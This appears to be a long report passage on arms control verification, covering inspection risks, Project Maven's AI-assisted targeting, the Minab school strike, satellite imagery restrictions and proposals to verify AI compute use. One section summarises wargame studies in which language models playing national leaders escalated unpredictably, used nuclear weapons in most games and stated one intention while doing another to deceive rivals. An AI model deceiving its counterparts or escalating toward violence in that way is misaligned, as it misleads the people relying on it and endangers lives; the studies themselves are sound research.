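| | Poor satellites | Better satellites | Better satellites and better analysis |
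|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that might hide the weapon | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Visits needed for an even chance | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Launchers exposed per visit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Visits the state can safely allow | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

Better satellites help at first because they rule out sites, so inspectors need fewer visits. In the last column, software also combines what inspectors notice with satellite images, so each visit reveals more. Inspectors need fewer visits than before, but the state can no longer accept even those.

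### Battleships, Iraq and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence comes from the years between the world wars. In the Washington and London naval treaties, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because reservists looked like civilians and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

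Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and British officials feared that inspections would expose Britain's weakness to a friendly country, France. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France learned this, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Iraq had a stronger reason to fear inspectors, because the units that hid its weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at Saddam's palaces and at sites connected with his security service.

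Coe and Vaynman argue that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful, because the invasion went ahead even though Blix had reported that Iraq was giving his inspectors the access they asked for. A few months of access may have been too little to undo years of suspicion, but if so, preventing the war required more than access.

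During the talks that led to the 1987 INF Treaty, governments changed their estimates of the risk of inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed giving inspectors access to just one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

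The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They are therefore important cases, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

There are also rival explanations. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that catches another cheating punishes it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington often does not, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better access would not deter cheating. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that governments avoid looking eager for a deal in case the other side demands concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. Vaynman added a political explanation in her 2026 book. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty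 caused by changes of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

### Showing what a sensor collects

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman asks how new technology changes the balance between detection and exposure. Her most useful idea is "demonstrable control", the monitoring side's ability to limit what a device collects and prove that limit to the other side. A human inspector offers little demonstrable control because the host can choose his route and confiscate his notes but cannot check what he remembers. A fixed camera offers more because the two sides can agree on its direction and resolution. But such an agreement would not have exposed the antennas reportedly hidden in Iraq's camera relays.

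Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. By April 2021 nearly 1,000 satellites weighing roughly 1 to 10 kilograms were in operation, and companies and universities owned about 80 per cent of them. A state gives away little by signing a treaty that relies on satellites already passing overhead. Commercial images also let a government show the public a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can do. But if a country knows what satellites can see, it can work out what it has to hide.

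She expects AI to make agreements less likely overall, although it helps a state sort through images it already has. If inspectors use an AI program, its owner might have to reveal how it works to prove what it can and cannot extract from the data, and the same methods may have other military uses. The inspected state also cannot tell which harmless-looking details will become valuable once software combines them with many others. These problems leave no room for a deal in the table's last column.

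Some of her doubts about AI are dated. She cites image-recognition programs making bizarre mistakes, but newer systems are much more capable. That makes AI more useful for detecting violations, but it also strengthens her argument about exposure. As a remedy, she proposes that rivals develop a monitoring tool together from the start, so that each knows the tool's limits. Otherwise, she thinks, familiar cameras and human observers may remain easier to accept because everyone understands what they can reveal.

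### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why states find some technologies easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used almost everywhere, an inspector checking one use is likely to learn about many others.

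| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each state's own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006 and space technology after 1970: proposals but no agreements |

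They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s, early 1980s and late 1980s. Repair craft posed the same problem as inspector satellites, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Worsening relations do not fully explain the first failure, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stuck.

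Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, five were neutral and none counted against it. However, they also did the technology ratings themselves, and some of their ratings are generous. For example, they count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary does not record that states considered one. It does record this for drones and cyber weapons.

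A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but an agreement succeeded in 1972. Two changes probably helped, though their effects are hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the superpowers had moved them into silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads.

Vaynman and Volpe's distinction between military and civilian uses also leaves out the difference between armed and unarmed military aircraft, which mattered for the Predator. The unarmed Predator was already a military aircraft, so an observer could identify it correctly and still not know whether it would later carry missiles. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, but they left components such as microprocessors out of their cases, so their results have little direct bearing on monitoring AI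 chips.

### Inspections that did not lead to attack

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty in 1988. Inspections continued, with a gap, under the START treaties until 2020, and neither country attacked the other.

This is weaker evidence against Coe and Vaynman than it looks. States sign inspection agreements when they expect the inspections to be fairly safe, so most existing agreements should be peaceful. Each side also had a large nuclear force to retaliate with, and had already located the other's silos by satellite. The treaties do show that foreign inspectors can regularly enter some of a country's most sensitive bases without making war more likely.

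West Germany is a more interesting case because it had no nuclear weapons of its own. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack. The inspectors would see civilian nuclear plants and learn little about the country's defences. Unlike Iraq, West Germany also had American protection.

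### Sensors that find hidden missiles

A state can become easier to attack even if it admits no inspectors. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces vulnerable. A country can protect its missiles by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them or building more of them. Lieber and Press think the first two methods are losing their value, while cuts since the Cold War have weakened the third.

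The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. It concludes that an attack could plausibly destroy even 200 silos. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, aiming two at each silo would leave an average of two silos standing in 2017, compared with about 166 in 1985. The chance of destroying all 200 in 2017 would be about 13 per cent, rising to about 82 per cent with a third warhead for each silo.

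Silos are easy to find, so monitoring matters more for missiles on trucks and submarines. Aircraft failed to stop Iraq's mobile launchers in 1991. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made such launchers easier to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

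The ability to locate an enemy's missiles can create pressure on both sides in a crisis. The stronger country may be tempted to destroy the missiles while it knows where they are. The weaker one may fear this and disperse its missiles or put them on higher alert, which can look like preparation for an attack. In peacetime, it may build more missiles. Lieber and Press oppose further cuts in nuclear weapons because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets. This is awkward for arms control because the satellites that made missile treaties possible also help to make small arsenals vulnerable.

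Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trend but thinks Lieber and Press may have exaggerated how far it has gone. Their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret. Their study of mobile missiles covers North Korea, and they concede that its results do not directly apply to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear arsenals in past crises but have never carried one out. The attacker has to be almost certain of finding every weapon, because even one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

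### Attacks on shared sensors

Sensors can also cause escalation when they become targets. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton 2018) uses "entanglement" for the links between nuclear command systems and non-nuclear war. Some of these systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, also guide defences against non-nuclear missiles. Russian warning radars can track satellites, which may help Russia attack them, and China's air-defence radars protect both its nuclear and conventional forces.

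Russia might attack those satellites because American defences were shooting down its non-nuclear missiles over Europe. Washington might then mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, a danger Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

A second danger arises because American plans for limiting the damage of a nuclear war depend on finding enemy missiles before they launch. If China began disabling the sensors needed to do this, Washington might feel that it had to act while it could still find the missiles. Likewise, American attacks on Chinese or Russian radars might convince Beijing or Moscow that the United States would attack their nuclear weapons next.

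In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reply that such theories rarely explain why a leader would choose nuclear war. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders almost always have other options. They point out that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles featured in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan without causing nuclear escalation.

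Their objection is strong against the idea that an attack on a radar would automatically bring a nuclear response, but weaker against Acton, who thinks that nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside enemy territory are more likely than immediate nuclear use. Those steps could still make a war much worse. The historical cases are also few, and none included a sustained campaign against a nuclear power's warning sensors.

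A closer test came in May 2024, when a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Moscow had little reason to think a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. An American attack on the same radar would have been much more alarming.

One possible remedy is to reserve some satellites for nuclear warning, so that an enemy fighting a conventional war has no reason to attack them. Another is to deploy many cheaper satellites, so that losing a few matters less. Acton thinks both involve trade-offs and does not claim to know which design is best. He recommends that a senior Pentagon official check for these risks whenever the department buys equipment or plans a war.

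### Losing a monitor

Too little monitoring can also be dangerous, because officials who cannot see a rival's weapons may assume the worst. For example, Americans believed in a missile gap until CORONA's photographs disproved it.

In Iraq, the worst-case assumption lasted much longer. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had hidden its programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure the agencies. In fact, Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

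The departure of UN inspectors in December 1998 removed the best source of evidence against that presumption, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the agencies had reached the same conclusion in 1997, when inspectors were still working in Iraq. By the time inspectors returned in November 2002, American officials had spent years treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so finding no stockpiles was unlikely to change their minds quickly.

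## From labelling images to choosing targets with AI, 2017–2026

American officials had too few pictures of their rivals before CORONA, but by 2017 the armed forces had more than their analysts could look at. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded some video that nobody watched, and commercial satellites added to the backlog. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

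The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software for the first review of images. In 2026, a system that grew out of the project helped American forces attack more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day.

### Labelling drone video

Maven's first programs used computer vision to find objects such as trucks. People trained them by marking these objects in thousands of images. The current version draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

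Maven supported targeting from the start. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its original job as searching drone footage for militants' hideouts that the United States might attack. The software helped with the "find" stage of the targeting cycle and part of the "fix" stage, and people did the rest.

Google was an early contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), and several engineers resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The project continued, and Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data from different sources, soon took over Google's role. Google has since dropped those restrictions and agreed to provide its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

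### From detection to a strike order

The next addition was data fusion, which combines information from many sensors into one picture. Drone video, radar and intercepted signals often came in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said his staff had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, puts the data on a single map.

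Palantir then added weapon selection to the map. A user can select a detected object and see which aircraft or other forces could attack it, ranked by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this had previously required eight or nine systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand.

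The last addition was language models, which are AI models trained largely on text and can answer questions and draft documents. In November 2024 Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Maven users can ask a model about documents they upload, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or ask it to suggest courses of action. Another tool helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies, which is usually slow.

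Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because a ranked list of points of interest is similar to a target list awaiting approval.

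Arming the Predator put the sensor and the weapon on one aircraft, whereas Maven uses software to connect sensors and weapons on separate machines. In this report's terms, Maven is therefore a case of reusing data. Both changes leave fewer people in a position to object. With Maven, an officer must still approve each strike, but might see a target only after the software has detected it, ranked it and matched it with a weapon.

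### What the numbers measure

Most of the published figures about Maven come from people who built it, bought it or support it. They mainly measure size and speed.

| Figure | Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 data sources | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS | Inputs to the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, in 2024 | Whether the data was correct or current |
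| About 20 people matching a staff of more than 2,000 | An assessment quoted by CSIS | An Army corps's targeting performance in exercises in 2023 and 2024, compared with a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war | How the corps would perform against a real enemy, and the work of people outside the cell |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS | Targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war with Maven's help | How many Maven found, and how many were the right targets |

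The first-day figure is weaker evidence about finding targets than it appears. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials count more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. The average after the first day was about 320 a day. The most likely reason for the drop is that planners had prepared much of the first day's list before the war. Striking 1,000 places in a day also requires many missiles and aircraft, however good the software is.

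An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these would make it 50 times faster, but neither number measures whether the targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the exercise result it cites does not test this. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

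Speed did not win the war either. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop those limits and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "Supply Chain Risk", which required military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results.

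The dispute had little to do with what Maven was doing in Iran. An officer approved each strike, at least formally, so the ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered these strikes. Baker (2026) complains in *Kill Chain* that the public argued about Claude and ignored Maven, which ran the targeting.

A supplier's refusal can still cause delay. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another on classified networks. He said it would never again depend on just one. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to provide models for those networks, so the next refusal will be less disruptive for the Pentagon.

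Maven has kept growing. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five major commands. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them use it to choose targets. The Marines, for example, also use it to file routine situation reports. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent budgeted programme by the end of September.

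### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials.

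The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. They also show new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, still coded the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

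An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

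Officials apparently had another chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, and did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Whether AI contributed is much less clear. Investigators looked into it, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blamed people. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, but in the same article calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor mentions press reports of "over-reliance on AI". The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested about 1,000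 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the Times's description of what Claude does.

The wrong label was older than Maven's language models and could have misled officers working entirely on paper. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade, and American forces bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people. It is still unclear whether Maven's speed left officers less time to check the Minab entry, and whether they could see how old it was. CNN's report of "expediency" is consistent with speed being to blame, but commanders planning to hit 1,000 targets in a day would have been in a hurry even without AI.

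Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag anything that looks civilian. Such a check might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, officials already had automatic warnings and ignored them, so another warning would help only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

### Pictures of American bases for anyone to see

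While the United States was using AI to sort images of Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision was using it to find aircraft, ships and missile defences in images of American forces. MizarVision owns no satellites and publishes labelled versions of other companies' images.

On 27 February, about a day before the war began, MizarVision posted that seven F-22 fighters were parked at Ovda air base in Israel and four more were on the runway. It also showed warning and communications aircraft at Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia. On 28 February it showed the positions of Patriot air-defence batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar. It tracked the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln partly by following a patrol plane that seemed to be protecting it. FlightGlobal reported that Iran later attacked several of the places shown, but that it was unclear whether Iran had used the pictures.

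The US government concluded that three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, had provided Iran with satellite imagery, and imposed sanctions on them on 8 May, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). But the public evidence does not connect a particular picture to a particular strike, and Iran had other sources. In 2024 it had acquired a satellite built by another of the three firms, and Russia was reportedly giving it targeting information.

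MizarVision's pictures were more useful to Iran for showing which aircraft were at a large air base and where the air defences stood than for finding the base, which Iran could do without them. To be useful in this way, the pictures had to arrive before the aircraft or defences moved.

MizarVision does not say where it gets its images. They may come from China's Jilin satellites, though some specialists doubt that these could produce pictures so sharp. A Chinese research group compared the images with satellites' known orbits and concluded that most came from American and European companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reported that some appeared to come from the American company Vantor (formerly part of Maxar) and Europe's Airbus. Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese customers, and Airbus did not respond. Planet Labs,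 another American company, said it had checked the wartime pictures and none were from its satellites.

If some of the images did come from Western companies, a ban on direct sales to MizarVision was not enough to stop it from getting them. Resellers offer satellite images to many customers, any of whom could pass on a copy.

### Planet's blackout

Planet operates more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March it announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days. In a notice dated 9 March, it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases. The company told customers it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

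On 4 April the hold became indefinite, covering images from about 8 March onwards. Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this voluntarily, although Vantor said it had received no explicit request. Planet would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

The government could also order American satellite operators, under their licences, to withhold images for national security, a power known as "shutter control". It has never formally used this power. Since 2020 the rules have required any such order to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Asking companies to act voluntarily avoided these limits. The companies had reason to agree, since the government is a major customer. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* notes that in 2022 American officials encouraged the same industry to publish pictures of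 Russian forces in Ukraine.

The 14-day delay is easier to defend than the indefinite one because aircraft and mobile launchers can move within two weeks. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that two weeks "solves the targeting problem" and suspected that the longer hold had more to do with embarrassment. Iran also had its own satellite images and was publishing them to advertise the damage. This weakens one argument for the longer hold, that even old pictures show which attacks succeeded (the "assess" step).

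The blackout hurt journalists and monitors most in the first days after an attack. Planet's images had helped show that the strike at Minab hit the school as well as the base, while President Trump was blaming Iran. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours, when governments are still arguing about what happened. Reporters told CJR they had dropped stories about the positions of forces and damage to American equipment.

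Some found other sources of images. Bellingcat, an investigative group, used European radar satellites to map damage, and other outlets bought pictures from Airbus. The Washington Post used images released by Iran to study attacks on American bases, checking them against older Planet pictures and lower-resolution European ones. The Post found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 military sites, far more than had been publicly known. The restrictions did not keep the damage secret, but they made American reporters depend on pictures chosen by Iran, which had caused the damage.

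Arms control monitors had a similar problem. In early March Vantor said its images showed reconstruction at Iranian nuclear and missile sites. Within days it had stopped its occasional public releases of images from the Gulf. Outside observers lost that source over possible misuse, although CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images.

### Language models in simulated crises

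Maven's assistants help officers who are already fighting a war, but language models have also been tested as national leaders in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which five models played eight fictional countries over 14 days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They often built up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

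*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between newer models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each playing the leader of a nuclear-armed state. The models could announce one intention and do something else, and sometimes did so to deceive each other. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, usually on a limited scale. No model chose to surrender or give way, although some reduced the level of violence.

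The 95 per cent figure does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. The researcher chose the dispute, the available actions and what counted as winning, and the results depended on such choices. For example, OpenAI's model was much more restrained when a game had no deadline. The models may also have recognised the situation as a game or drawn on the many war stories in their training data. Human players can also be reckless in simulations, where nobody dies.

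*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) helps with that last problem by comparing models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts and some older language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices, so they were poor stand-ins for particular people.

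None of these experiments tested the way Maven is used, in which a model advises an officer who makes the decision. A closer test would give officers ranked target lists containing some outdated entries, vary the time they had to review them, and count how many mistakes they caught with and without the model's help.

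## Proposals to verify the use of AI computing power, 2023–2026

Researchers have designed many ways for governments to check how their rivals use AI chips, but the United States and China have not agreed to any of them. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, a group of Chinese and Western researchers wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research and testing.

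### The size of a training run

A rule about the size of training runs is the simplest to check. Under the agreement Daley imagines, the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A technical office run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

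Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The run then takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

An agreement could also limit operations per second, which would cap the size of a cluster instead of the size of a run. Either way, it has to specify which types of chip count towards the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips.

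In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the monitor's job in two. The monitor has to confirm that declared work matches its owner's description and follows the rules. It also has to confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, at either known or hidden data centres.

The difficulty depends heavily on the threshold. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 69 million chip-hours, or 32 per cent, so a monitor could leave a quarter of the total unexplained and still rule out such a run. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 0.3 per cent, so the monitor would have to account for almost every chip-hour to rule it out.

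The lower figure comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that believes superintelligent AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train its V3 model.

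### Satellites and power meters

The least intrusive methods need no permission from the country being monitored. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require, and puts satellite images and estimates of electricity use in the group that requires the least. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips in the example would draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs a large substation and heavy transmission lines, and infrared sensors can detect its heat.

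Governments can use satellites to find large AI computing sites today. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips, somewhat useful for sites with 1,000, and not useful for smaller ones.

Satellites can show that a site exists but not what it computes. Wasil and colleagues suggested converting a site's energy use into a rough count of operations. Two years later, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out almost nothing.

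The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier run the declared work again. If capacity means running flat out for 90 days, 5.9 per cent of the example cluster's capacity is about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be good enough to police a threshold of 10²⁶ but not MIRI's, which is 46 times lower than the remaining uncertainty. (The A100 is an older chip, and the figures for newer ones may differ.)

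To help verifiers interpret power readings, MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification suggests giving them temporary access to samples of a site's work, so that they learn what harmless activity looks like. However, this access would also reveal some of the site's work to them.

### Registers and inspections

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, that this could start almost immediately. They propose mainly tracking chips rather than buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a monitor can follow each one from the factory.

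The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each site's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment connecting them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have to be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

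Inspectors cannot enforce a low threshold at a large site through occasional visits. The example cluster would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, while the draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors who suspect a violation. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring at declared sites, and requires chips to be switched off if nobody can verify what they are doing.

### Devices on the network

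In a training run, each chip works on part of the problem and repeatedly sends its results to the others. Running a finished model, known as inference, mostly moves text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to limit training. A data centre could have fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

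They think this would need only physical access and minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Of the mechanisms here, it most resembles the ABM Treaty's rules on where radars could be built, because it limits what the equipment can do regardless of its owner's intentions. Like the baffles that Soviet negotiators offered for Krasnoyarsk, it also has the weakness that it could be undone quickly, since reconnecting a network takes much less time than building a new data centre.

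Other devices would measure the traffic instead of limiting it. A network tap could calculate a short digital fingerprint of everything passing between chips. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. If the owner later shows the data to a verifier, the verifier can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a system for a whole cluster. The system would provide evidence of what known chips did, but others would still have to judge whether the work was allowed and look for undeclared chips.

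Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, say that monitoring equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, but that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of fingerprinting traffic at scale. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list both the taps and the software to interpret them as open problems. The estimate of several months probably applies to simple devices.

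A tap would have access to the most sensitive traffic in the building, so the inspected country would have to be sure that it was used only for verification. The camera relays in Iraq also had a legitimate purpose, but the Americans reportedly hid antennas inside them.

### Running the work again

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The owner regularly saves a snapshot of the model, notes which training data came next and records fingerprints of both. The verifier later picks a stretch of the run at random, starts from the saved snapshot, repeats the calculations and compares the result with what the owner recorded.

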